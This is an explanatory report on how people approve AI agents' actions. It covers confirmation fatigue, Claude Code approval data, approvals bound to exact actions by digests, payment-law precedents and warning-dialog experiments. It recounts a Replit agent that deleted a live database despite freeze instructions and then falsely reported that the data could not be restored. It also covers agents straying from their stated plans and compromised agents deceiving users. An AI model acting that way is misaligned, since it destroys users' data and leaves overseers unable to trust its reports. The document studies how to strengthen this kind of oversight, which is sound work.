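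If people are weighing pros and cons, their care should depend on the stakes, whereas if they are acting out of habit, it should depend on what the request looks like. There is some evidence for each. Consistent with the formula, 82.2% of practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake would do less damage.

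The app-store experiment is better evidence of habit. After three weeks, students whose warnings changed in appearance were still rejecting 76% of the forbidden apps, while students whose warnings stayed the same were rejecting 55%. Both groups faced the same risks, had the same reward for finishing, and suffered no harm from a bad app. If students had decided by weighing the risks against the reward, both groups should have rejected apps at the same rate. Such weighing could explain why rejections fell in both groups, since students may have worked out that the apps were harmless, but it doesn't easily explain the 21-point difference between them.

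### What users of Claude Code approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of single requests in Claude Code. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a rate of 93%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show this, since most requests are probably for routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. The increase from 93% is also ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have started proposing better commands. The group answering requests may have changed too, since some users switched to the automated reviewer in the meantime. Anthropic doesn't provide the breakdown needed to separate these explanations.

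Anthropic supports its suggestion by pointing out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. The same people who almost never refuse a command are evidently willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject one because it is too ambitious, misses a requirement or uses the wrong software library, none of which concerns safety. In Claude Code, rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one, so it has little downside.

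Simple arithmetic could account for much of the difference. Suppose a plan contains 16 steps, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one, independently of the others. The chance of objecting to at least one is:

```
1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%
```

This user is no stricter about each step of the plan than about a single command, but rejects 39% of plans and only 3% of commands. Real plans vary in length and their steps are not independent, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate. Still, it shows that the gap between 3% and 39% can't measure how much more carefully people read plans.

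Users' settings provide different evidence, because they show people choosing not to see requests at all. An allow-rule lets an agent run matching commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed any program written in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is also broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

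Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

Some of these users may have made a considered choice. Someone working on a disposable copy of a project has little to lose, so a broad rule applies the formula's answer once instead of hundreds of times. Other evidence suggests that many people just want the requests to stop. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and that only 3 read prompts carefully. The users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* who switched on YOLO mode had the same motive. The first study's sample is tiny and the second study drew on reports of trouble, so neither shows how common this motive is.

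A user irritated by the tenth request to run a harmless test might allow all Python programs. That rule would still apply after the irritation had passed, so it would also allow a script next month that uploads a customer database. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference.

### The planted command

Anthropic also reports an experiment that measured how people respond to a dangerous request. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work in an environment set up for the experiment. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded each tester's answer. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the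 text had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%. With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. The highest rate in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was 55%, but those volunteers had no task besides reviewing, and they saw unsafe requests far more often.

Testers also did worse after more requests. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so could the vigilance decrement or tiredness. The experiment had no equivalent of the yellow duck to distinguish between these causes.

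Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had seen 50 requests may have been people who worked quickly and approved everything. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in this group, so the 5% could be much less precise than the overall result.

Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. This high initial rate is harder to explain than the later increase, because habituation during the session had hardly begun and can't account for most of those approvals. Some testers may have brought the habit with them from using other agents, which would fit the research on generalisation. Others may not have understood the command. Anthropic calls it clearly dangerous, but the published account includes no test of whether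 the testers recognised the danger.

The testers may also have had good reason not to care, because they were working in someone else's test environment, where a destructive command could destroy nothing they valued. L was therefore close to zero, so by the formula, approving without reading was the better choice. People working on their own projects have more to lose and might refuse more often. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and many users at work are probably less careful than they were.

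Anthropic doesn't report the testers' legitimate approval rate, which we would also need to tell whether they answered purely by reflex. If they refused about 3% of harmless requests, as ordinary users of Claude Code seem to, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one. Their d′, or ability to tell the two apart, would then be about 0.8, well below the 1.26 for the least informative display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment but above the zero that pure reflex would produce. On this assumption, the group responded to the content, but only weakly. The same average could also come from a few testers who read most requests and many who read none.

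Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in an article announcing that an automated reviewer would become the default for many users, and poor human performance strengthens the case for that change. An outside company recruited the testers and recorded their answers, which offers some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose what to publish. In August 2026, the independent developer Simon Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the safety of its automated reviewer.

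### Months of reviewing agents' code

Most of the evidence from Claude Code comes from single points in time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects in 2025. These reviewers judged finished work rather than pending actions, and submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

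Yu and colleagues found that the share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. It was 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so.

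Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust, they may have approved more because of a growing backlog, or they may have stopped inspecting the code closely. The typical time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, which fits a backlog. Yu and colleagues favour a combination of habituation and a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the code more would have kept inspecting it just as closely.

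The increase in approvals and drop in comments could mean that the agents' code improved, rather than that approval became a habit. Reviewers write comments largely to point out problems, so better code would have this effect even if they read every line. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, which rules out a general loss of strictness. But the same pattern would appear if the agents were improving and the human programmers were not.

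The timing favours Yu and colleagues' explanation a little more. In their analysis, approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the date. Improvements to the agents should have made approvals rise with the date. However, each person's experience grows as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have received better code because they had learned to give the agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks.

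Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality. A third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, so habituation is a plausible part of the explanation. To find out how large a part, researchers would have to check whether the code people approved late in the study contained defects they would have caught at the start.

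## When the disclosure binds the agent: what that secures and why scrutiny can fall

Reading every request carefully does little good if the agent then does something else. Suppose the approver of the invoice email opens report.csv, finds only summary totals and presses "y". If the agent rewrites the file before the email goes out, the auditor receives something the approver never saw. A committed disclosure prevents this, because the software allows only what the request stated to run under that approval.

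### From the screen to the action

To bind the invoice email to its approval, the software between the agent and the email tool first writes the pending action in a standard form. An agent can write the same tool call in several ways, for example with the recipient before or after the attachment, so the standard form fixes the order and format of the fields. It also replaces vague references with exact ones. With labels and values invented for illustration, the invoice email might look like this:

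```
{"action": "send_email",
 "attachment": "report.csv",
 "attachment_digest": "7c1e…",
 "message_digest": "b40d…",
 "to": "audit@auditor.example"}
```

A digest is a short string that a mathematical function calculates from data of any length. With SHA-256, a common choice, it is 64 characters long. Changing one figure in report.csv produces a completely different digest, and the function's designers aimed to make it impractical to find two files with the same one. The software then calculates a digest of the whole record:

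```
approval digest = SHA-256(standard form of the action)
```

Because the record contains the file's own digest, a change to the address or to any row of report.csv also changes the approval digest.

Next, the software builds the approval screen from this record, not from the agent's own words. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet standard, forbids building the screen from a separately supplied description. The agent may add a reason of up to 280 characters, but the screen must present it as untrusted.

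When the approver says yes, the software stores the approval digest with the approver's identity, an expiry time and a random number that it will accept only once. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of teaching slides on this mechanism, uses an expiry time of 15 minutes. Just before the email tool runs, the software calculates the digest again from the pending action and makes three checks:

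```
run only if   digest of pending action = approved digest
        and   current time < expiry time
        and   random number not yet used
```

With a 15-minute limit, the invoice request would turn out as follows:

| After the approver says yes | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent changes the recipient | The digests differ, so the software blocks the email |
| The agent rewrites report.csv under the same name | The digests differ, so the software blocks the email |
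| The agent waits 20 minutes before sending | The approval has expired, so the software blocks the email |
| The agent tries to send a second copy | The approval has already been used, so the software blocks the copy |
| Nothing changes, and report.csv contains raw invoice rows | The software sends the email |

A lost connection complicates single use because the software may get no confirmation of whether the first attempt worked. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a solution for an agent that files access requests. If the agent repeats an identical request after a timeout, the receiving system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

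Facts outside the record can change too, so the UT Austin slides advise developers to recheck, at the last moment, any conditions the approver relied on. For the invoice email, the software might check that the company still employs this auditor.

All of this fails if the agent can send email some other way. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) requires that only the checking software hold the credential for the final action. The paper notes that programming agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials. Schrock's draft requires suppliers to declare how strong their enforcement is. In the strongest arrangement, the service that performs the action, such as a payment system, checks the approval itself. In the weakest, the software keeps evidence for later but blocks nothing.

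### The precedent in payments

European payment law already requires a similar link. When a customer pays online, the bank must normally ask for at least two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a phone. For remote payments, a 2018 EU regulation also requires dynamic linking, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and protect the displayed details from alteration. The code that confirms the payment must be specific to that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it.

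A customer who approves a €500 payment to a plumber therefore produces a code that is valid only for that amount and that plumber. The rule doesn't cover whether the customer owes the plumber €500.

Lawmakers could write this rule because two facts describe most of what matters about a payment, but no such list exists for agents' actions. The digest of the invoice email covers every row of report.csv, but the screen may show only the file's name, in which case the approver would commit the agent to contents they have never seen.

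Payment law has the same gap when a company pays many people at once. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* states that the code must be linked to every payee, but the payer need only be able to check the list. A payroll manager can therefore give a fully bound approval without reading any of the names. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, this consent is effective, but it may not be an autonomous authorisation of each payment.

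The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Designs for AI agents

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the payment principle to agents as a two-part criterion. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken control of the agent can't produce the approval, and if the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into a chat that the agent can write to fails the first part. An approval that names only a tool or a session fails the second, because it doesn't specify the arguments.

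Bindschaedler and colleagues start from the weakness of ordinary logs. An entry stating that Alice approved does not identify the version she saw, the steps that led to it or the rules in force at the time. In their design, the software performs an action that can't be undone only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| The steps the workflow took included the required approval | The agent did not reach the email by a path that skipped the approver |
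| The decision used the policy and records fixed at the start | Nobody changed the company's rules on auditors halfway through |
| The item matches the one approved | report.csv is the same file, byte for byte |
| A reused or automatic decision meets its own conditions | Last month's approval doesn't count unless the relevant facts are the same |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. In the translation cases, they used the records to trace extra disagreement with reviewers to a single rule that let some work skip review. This is evidence that the records are feasible and useful for audits. They did not compare the design with a working approval system, and replaying old cases can't show whether people would decide better or worse with it.

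Schrock's draft focuses on proof that outsiders can check. The approver signs the approval with a key that the company running the approval service does not hold, so the company can't forge a signature. The agent that proposes an action can never approve it, and a policy may require several approvers. The draft's running example is a bank transfer of $2.4 million with a 15-minute window. Schrock, who works for a company developing this protocol, published the current version in August 2026. It is a work in progress that expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

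Both designs are for actions with serious consequences. Schrock warns that people rubber-stamp approvals when there are too many, and tells organisations to reserve signed approvals for rare, high-risk actions.

The evidence that the source of the displayed text matters comes from a study with no human participants. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as automated reviewers. The models caught 98% of harmful requests when the display was drawn from the action itself, compared with 30% with other displays, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

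### Agents that depart from their plans

Binding matters most when an approver relies on what an agent has said it will do. The UT Austin slides describe how, in July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to freeze all changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. The instructions were only text, and the agent still had credentials that let it change the database. One missing safeguard the slides list is an approval bound to the exact database change.

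Most departures are less dramatic. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a stated plan with a log of actions in 2,646 of their programming sessions. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had stated. The researchers sorted planned and executed steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how far the two sequences differed:

```
divergence = 1 − (planned steps found in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps)
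```

Suppose an agent plans to read the invoices, run a calculation and write a report, but skips the calculation. It completes two of the three planned steps in order, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The median divergence in the study was also about 0.33, and the mean was 0.357.

These figures are approximate. A language model extracted the plans. The researchers checked 171 of the extracted steps by hand and found that the agent had not stated 33 of them, so some steps counted as abandoned were never in the agent's stated plan. The six types are also too broad to show some important differences. An agent that planned to write totals but wrote raw invoice rows would have a divergence of zero, because both steps count as writing.

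An agent can depart from its plan without the work going wrong. Developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code later if the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). An agent may drop a step because it turns out to be unnecessary, and software that enforced every step would block such adjustments or send the approver a new request for each one.

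Binding only the actions that have serious effects therefore makes more sense, and it leaves the agent some freedom elsewhere. In the invoice task, the agent could reorder its calculations without asking. The email would need its own approval after the agent has written report.csv, because the agent can't calculate the file's digest until the file exists.

### What binding leaves to the approver

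If report.csv contains raw invoice rows and nothing changes after the approval, every check succeeds and the auditor receives the rows. Binding proves that the action that runs is the one the approver agreed to, but not that the approver understood it or that it was safe. Schrock's draft states that a receipt doesn't establish comprehension, legality or safety, and that even a signed record of the display can't prove what appeared on the physical screen. Kodathala and colleagues also accept that a person can approve a harmful action that the screen describes truthfully.

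Binding the agent gives an approver no good reason to read less carefully. It removes the danger that the action will change after approval, but reading the screen could never have caught such a change, and every danger that reading could catch remains. In the formula for when reading is worthwhile, p × d × L > c, binding may even increase d, the gain from reading, because what the approver reads is now what will run.

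Approvers may still check less carefully, for at least four reasons. The request may look like an official form that people are used to accepting. Approvers may mistake a guarantee that the action matches the request for a guarantee that the action is safe. A finished plan may make "yes" the easiest answer, and approvers may believe that someone else has already checked it. Researchers have tested how a familiar layout affects people's responses to consent dialogs, and experiments with bank customers come close to testing whether people confuse the two guarantees. The effects of finished plans and of other people's checks are largely inferred. None of the evidence for these four reasons comes from committed disclosures by AI agents.

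### A familiar official layout

Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) reports a field experiment that tested 12 versions of a typical consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were less likely to agree when the request was polite or when the button wording suggested that the decision was voluntary, although earlier social psychology research had found that politeness encourages people to comply.

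Böhme and Köpsell argue that software licence agreements had trained people to click "accept". The more a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more often people accepted it blindly. Politeness probably had a small positive effect too, but the habit outweighed it. The researchers distinguished considered answers from automatic ones by how long people took to respond and whether they opened the online help.

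The experiment involved many real users, so it is strong evidence that presentation affects consent. It is weaker evidence about whether people consented by mistake, because some who accepted the version that looked like a licence agreement might also have accepted it after reading every word, and someone who answers quickly may already know the terms.

A committed disclosure could easily lead to the same habit. Software needs fixed templates to draw the screen reliably from the standard form, and for high-value actions Schrock's draft makes the template part of what the approver signs. Every email request will then have the same headings in the same order, and that kind of repetition leads to habituation. Developers could make this worse by filling the screen with digests, policy numbers and expiry times. These make a request look like a legal form, and few approvers can use a digest to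 judge an email.

Strict binding can also produce more requests. If the agent corrects a spelling mistake in an approved email, the digest changes and the approver has to answer again. If an agent makes 60 requests an hour and changes a tenth of the actions after approval, the approver gets six extra requests an hour, each almost identical to one they have just approved. After seeing several versions of the same email, the approver may miss an important change in the next one unless the screen highlights it.

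### When a match looks like safety

Banks have long relied on customers to check payment details before confirming a transfer. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) examined confirmation through a separate channel. In the version they tested with users, the bank texts the customer the payment details and a code, and the customer is supposed to check the details before entering the code.

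*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that about 21% of participants failed to notice when half the digits of the payee's account number had changed. When only one digit out of eight had changed, 61% of the altered payments went through. The text message showed the account that would actually receive the money, so these participants approved the wrong payment despite an accurate disclosure of the action.

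*Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (Haupert and Gabert, 2019) reports a different mistake. The researchers asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same confirmation method as at their own bank. In the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number, and the bank's confirmation page displayed the new one. Most participants did not verify their payments at all. Many compared the details with the confirmation page instead of the invoice, and found that they matched.

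These customers compared the details accurately, but the comparison was useless because both sets came from the altered payment. An approver could make the same mistake with the invoice email. The agent writes in the chat that it will send report.csv to the auditor, and the approval screen shows the same file and the auditor's address, so the two match. The approver should instead compare the file with their own instruction, "summary totals only". A message that the software has verified the request would make this mistake more tempting, although nobody has measured by how much.

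Participants with a technical background were less likely to approve the altered payment, and so were those with experience of several confirmation methods. Experience may help, but these participants may also have differed in other ways.

Software is much better suited to the matching itself. Alzomai and colleagues proposed having a phone photograph the payment page and compare it with the bank's message, so that the customer doesn't have to compare long numbers. The phone read the photograph correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. A digest check needs no photograph and detects a change of even one character.

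Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, object that confirmation makes customers process the same information twice. They propose that customers initially enter the critical details on a trusted device. A user of an agent could similarly enter the auditor's address in a form that the agent can't edit, and the software could compare it with the address in the email. However, a digest can't show whether a file follows the instruction "summary totals only", because that depends on what the contents mean. A person or another program still has to inspect the file.

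The request should distinguish matching from safety. A badge that reads "Verified" leaves the approver to guess what the software has verified. A more careful request would read: "Only this file can go to this address. Nobody has checked whether it contains totals only." The second sentence shows the approver what still needs checking. This wording may not be enough. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong answers without becoming more accurate, and security warnings have sometimes raised people's trust in a manipulated agent.

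### Finished plans and other people's checks

An agent usually presents a plan as finished work. Accepting it takes one click, while refusing it means explaining what is wrong and waiting for another version. Binding can make refusing more burdensome, because the agent has to prepare a new disclosure after any change. An approver who has a small doubt about one step out of ten may decide that starting again isn't worth the effort.

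This account is plausible, but usage data give it little support so far. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single requests, so they evidently don't approve plans automatically. Those plans mostly guide later work, though, and people might treat a plan differently if it bound the agent and were ready to run. The EBA's answer on batches shows that a legal system can accept approval of a whole list that the payer hasn't read, but it doesn't show how often payers read the list.

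Bindschaedler and colleagues' design makes it easier to disagree by letting the approver edit the proposed action. The software stores digests of the original, the change and the result, and it runs only the edited version. An approver who finds raw rows in report.csv could replace the file and approve the corrected email in one decision.

A committed disclosure may also lead the approver to think that somebody competent has already examined the action. Before the invoice request reaches the approver, software may have confirmed that the auditor is a permitted recipient and that the company's policy allows email. A manager may have signed as well. These checks are real, but none requires anyone to open report.csv. The closest evidence comes from a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which some programmers accepted faulty code because it had passed automatic checks.

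Adding an approver can cancel its own benefit if both people relax. Suppose each of two approvers would let through 24% of unsafe requests when working alone, and that their mistakes are independent. If an action needs both to agree, the share of unsafe requests that gets through is:

```
0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 6%
```

If each relies on the other and lets through 50%, the result is:

```
0.50 × 0.50 = 25%
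```

Two approvers would then do no better than one careful person. In practice they would probably do worse, because both see the same screen and are likely to miss the same things. In Wolfe and colleagues' baggage experiments, adding a second searcher did not improve detection of rare targets. Nobody has tested whether a signed or bound request makes approvers rely on each other more.

### The missing comparison

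A search found no experiment that gave people identical requests and told only some of them that the agent was bound by the disclosure. Hossain and colleagues' ledger design checks the file and recipient again if they change after approval, but their experiment can't fill this gap because its four displays also differed in the information they contained or how they arranged it.

In a simple direct test, researchers would show two groups the same text and tell one of them that only the displayed action could run. They would then compare how many unsafe and harmless requests each group approved, how long each took and how well each understood the requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe approval rate from 24% to 34%, each group would need to make about 320 decisions on unsafe requests, and more if each person made several. Hossain and colleagues had 120 such decisions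 per display.

The size of any effect matters because binding has a real benefit to set against it. Let s be the number of requests per 1,000 that are harmful as displayed, and m the number of actions per 1,000 that would become harmful by changing after approval. If each mistake costs the same, binding reduces total harm when:

```
s × (U with binding − U without binding) < m
```

Here U is again the unsafe approval rate. Suppose s is 10, m is 2 and U is 24% without binding. Binding is worthwhile as long as U stays below 44% with it. If m is only 0.2, because actions rarely change after approval, the limit falls to 26%, and even a slight loss of attention would outweigh the benefit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured departures from plans, not changes to actions already approved, so their results don't provide a value for m.

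An organisation can check its own approvals for signs that people are paying less attention. Schrock recommends monitoring how quickly people sign and how often they refuse, since very fast signatures suggest that nobody has reviewed the action. The draft also recommends drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the display deliberately doesn't match the action. These drills test whether people read what they sign. To test whether they also judge it, the organisation would need requests in which the display is accurate but the action is wrong, such as a request to email raw invoice rows that shows exactly which rows would be sent.

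## Designs that try to make approvers stop and judge

An approver who has stopped reading requests will approve a harmful one even if the screen describes it accurately and the agent can do only what the screen shows. Designers of security warnings have tried to get such people to look again by changing how a warning looks, blocking the "yes" button for a few seconds, asking people questions, and checking their answers afterwards.

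People don't click through every warning, so the research on habituation doesn't rule out designs like these. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used field data on more than 25 million warnings shown by Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past about a third of Firefox's warnings that a site's connection might not be secure, and 70.2% of Chrome's.

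Users of the two browsers faced much the same threats, so the design of the warnings probably explains part of the difference. But Firefox could also permanently remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome users at the time had to dismiss the same warning again on later visits. Continuing was also often harmless. According to Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*, badly configured servers and firewalls set off many of these warnings. A low click-through rate therefore shows that people heed warnings, but not that they heed the ones that signal real threats.

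### Warnings that change their appearance

People habituate to a warning because it matches what they have seen before, so one remedy is to keep changing it. Anderson and colleagues designed a "polymorphic" warning, which looks different each time it appears. In two experiments, one using brain scans and the other mouse tracking, people habituated to it much less than to conventional warnings. Vance and colleagues report that four of the team's 12 variations held attention best: a warning symbol, a red background, a shaking movement and a zoom. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), the advantage lasted throughout a five-day experiment.

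The extra attention also affected decisions in the app-store experiment, where students who saw a changing warning went on rejecting more of the forbidden apps. That warning had 16 versions, half of them animated, and the researchers rotated the versions in use every four days. If both groups start from the same point, the model for the changing warning is:

```
odds of rejection = 8.0 × e^(−0.012 × n)
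```

By this model, changing the appearance of warnings slows the decline in rejections but doesn't stop it. About 160 changing warnings would lower the chance of rejection as much as 71 unchanging ones did. At 60 requests an hour, that would take a little under three hours instead of a little over one, if habituation works the same way at that speed.

This design adds little work for approvers, because a new colour takes no extra time to read. The main risk is that it irritates them. Bonnie Anderson, one of the researchers, said in BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications* that even a few variations can have a substantial effect, but that it is hard to get people's attention without annoying them. The app-store analysis covers only warnings that listed a forbidden permission, so it can't show whether the changing design also made students reject more harmless apps.

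A red background may make the approver of the invoice email look at the box again, but it doesn't draw their attention to the contents of report.csv. Constant variation could also make a fake approval screen harder to recognise. A designer could instead keep the layout stable and change it only when something about the request is unusual, such as a new recipient. A change would then alert the approver to something unusual, though only if the software can detect it.

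### Forcing attention to the decisive field

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested designs that direct users to the one part of a dialog that should decide their choice. Most designs blocked the risky option until some time had passed or the user had done something. The block began only when the user moved the mouse to the risky button, and users could always cancel immediately.

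In the first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games saw a dialog asking whether to install Microsoft software. The listed publisher was "Microsoft Corporation" for about half of them and a misspelled imitation for the rest. A separate experiment tested the designs after repetition. Participants had five minutes to dismiss as many dialogs as they could. At first, the highlighted field only showed a count of the dialogs. Halfway through, its text changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

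| Design | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real publisher | Noticed the new message at once, after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Field in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Highlight that moves to the field, then a delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Moving highlight, then text that reappears gradually | 34% | 64% | 56% |
| User must swipe the mouse across the field | 36% | 56% | 58% |
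| User must retype the field | 32% | 60% | 74% |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the fake publisher's software almost as often as the real publisher's. Retyping nearly halved the unsafe installations and hardly affected the legitimate ones. The yellow field did almost as well with people who had never seen it, but after repetition it was no better than the ordinary dialog. People could dismiss the yellow dialogs faster and so saw more of them, but even when the researchers cut the number to 22, about as many as the other groups saw, at most 20% noticed the new message. A test on first-time users can therefore make a design look much better than it will be after an hour's use.

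A small extra pop-up that asked people to check the publisher did little, and 55% still installed the fake software. Many programs use this kind of second confirmation. People can dismiss it without looking at the publisher field, but they have to at least find the field to swipe across it or retype it.

The blocking designs took extra time, and retyping took the longest. Participants took a median of 37 seconds to complete their first swipe, though practice reduced this to under five. Even then, swiping added three or four seconds to each dialog, which would add up to three to four minutes an hour for an approver who gets 60 requests an hour.

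In the original experiment, the repetition lasted only a few minutes, and nobody had anything at stake. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues themselves call it artificial in their follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*. Vance and colleagues' review reports that in the follow-up, the share of people who immediately noticed a change fell to a third when a dialog was shown more often. Some participants in the original experiment may also have pressed "No" sooner because the blocking designs annoyed them and they wanted a way out.

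Retyping can also make people notice a warning sign without making them stop and judge it. Of the 96 people who had to retype the fake publisher's name, 31 did so and installed the software. Afterwards, 23 of those 31 could pick the name from a list, so they had taken in the warning sign and gone ahead. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

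The designer also has to know in advance which detail matters. For a software installation, it is the publisher. For the invoice email, it is what report.csv contains. Making the approver retype the auditor's address would draw their attention to a detail that is correct. The software would instead have to block the "yes" button until the approver had previewed the file, or show a statement of what sending it would do.

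### Designs that only add refusals

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' second experiment used the same deception with a game that requested permission to use the player's computer. The harmless version requested permission to store a website cookie, and the suspicious one requested access to every file. The d′ values in the final column, calculated from the published counts, measure how well people tell the two kinds of request apart.

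| Design | Granted access to all files | Granted permission for a cookie | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 51% | 57% | 0.17 |
| Moving highlight and 5-second delay | 27% | 36% | 0.26 |
| Moving highlight and 10-second delay | 19% | 24% | 0.16 |
| User must retype the field | 7% | 23% | 0.74 |

The 10-second delay cut unsafe approvals from 51% to 19%, but it cut harmless approvals almost as sharply. Cancelling 60% of people's approvals at random would have had practically the same effect, leaving rates of about 20% for unsafe actions and 23% for harmless ones. People apparently gave up waiting, whatever they were asked to approve.

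The groups with delays had fewer than 40 people for each version of the request, so the exact figures are unreliable, and some people may have had good reasons to refuse a cookie. The pattern still shows why a design that only produces more refusals has failed. Such a design blocks useful actions along with harmful ones and doesn't help people tell them apart.

The harm from unnecessary refusals is easy to underestimate because harmless requests are much more common than dangerous ones. If 10 of 1,000 requests were dangerous and people approved both kinds at the rates in the table, the 10-second delay would stop about three more dangerous actions than the ordinary dialog and block about 335 more harmless ones. Each blocked harmless action would leave someone with work to redo, and users who keep losing work because of a safeguard have a reason to turn it off.

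People who understand a warning better may still not distinguish high risks from low ones. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2011) tested redesigned warnings with 733 people. Some of the redesigns significantly improved participants' understanding and their motivation to choose the safest action, but the researchers could not show that people responded differently when the risk was high than when it was low.

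### Interruptions that are cheap to check

The experiment by Li and colleagues compared three ways of warning people working with a compromised AI agent. Participants worked through tasks drawn from nine scenarios. Some saw only a notice at the start, some saw a reminder beside each answer, and others got an alert that stopped their work when the agent produced something suspicious.

| Warning | Noticed something wrong | Correctly identified the deception |
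|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | – |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The widely quoted figure of 8.6% therefore comes from the group shown the weakest warning, only 24% of whom remembered seeing it. Interrupting people helped, but three-quarters of those interrupted still noticed nothing.

The alert helped more when people could easily check the agent's work. When the agent wrote a cover letter, the alert raised the share of people who noticed a problem to 40%, from 6.3% with the opening notice. For a web search, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%. Travel bookings and inboxes take more effort to check, and the alert raised the share only from 7.9% to 15% for bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for inboxes. An alert on the invoice email would probably help more if it opened a preview of the attachment than if it told the approver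 to be careful.

These results call for some caution. Li and colleagues report their group sizes inconsistently, as about 100 people in each of three groups in one passage and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. They counted participants as having noticed even if they were unsure whether anything was wrong. Every scenario also contained a deception, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and a warning that made people suspicious of everything would have scored well. The researchers also didn't follow participants over time to see whether they got used to the alert.

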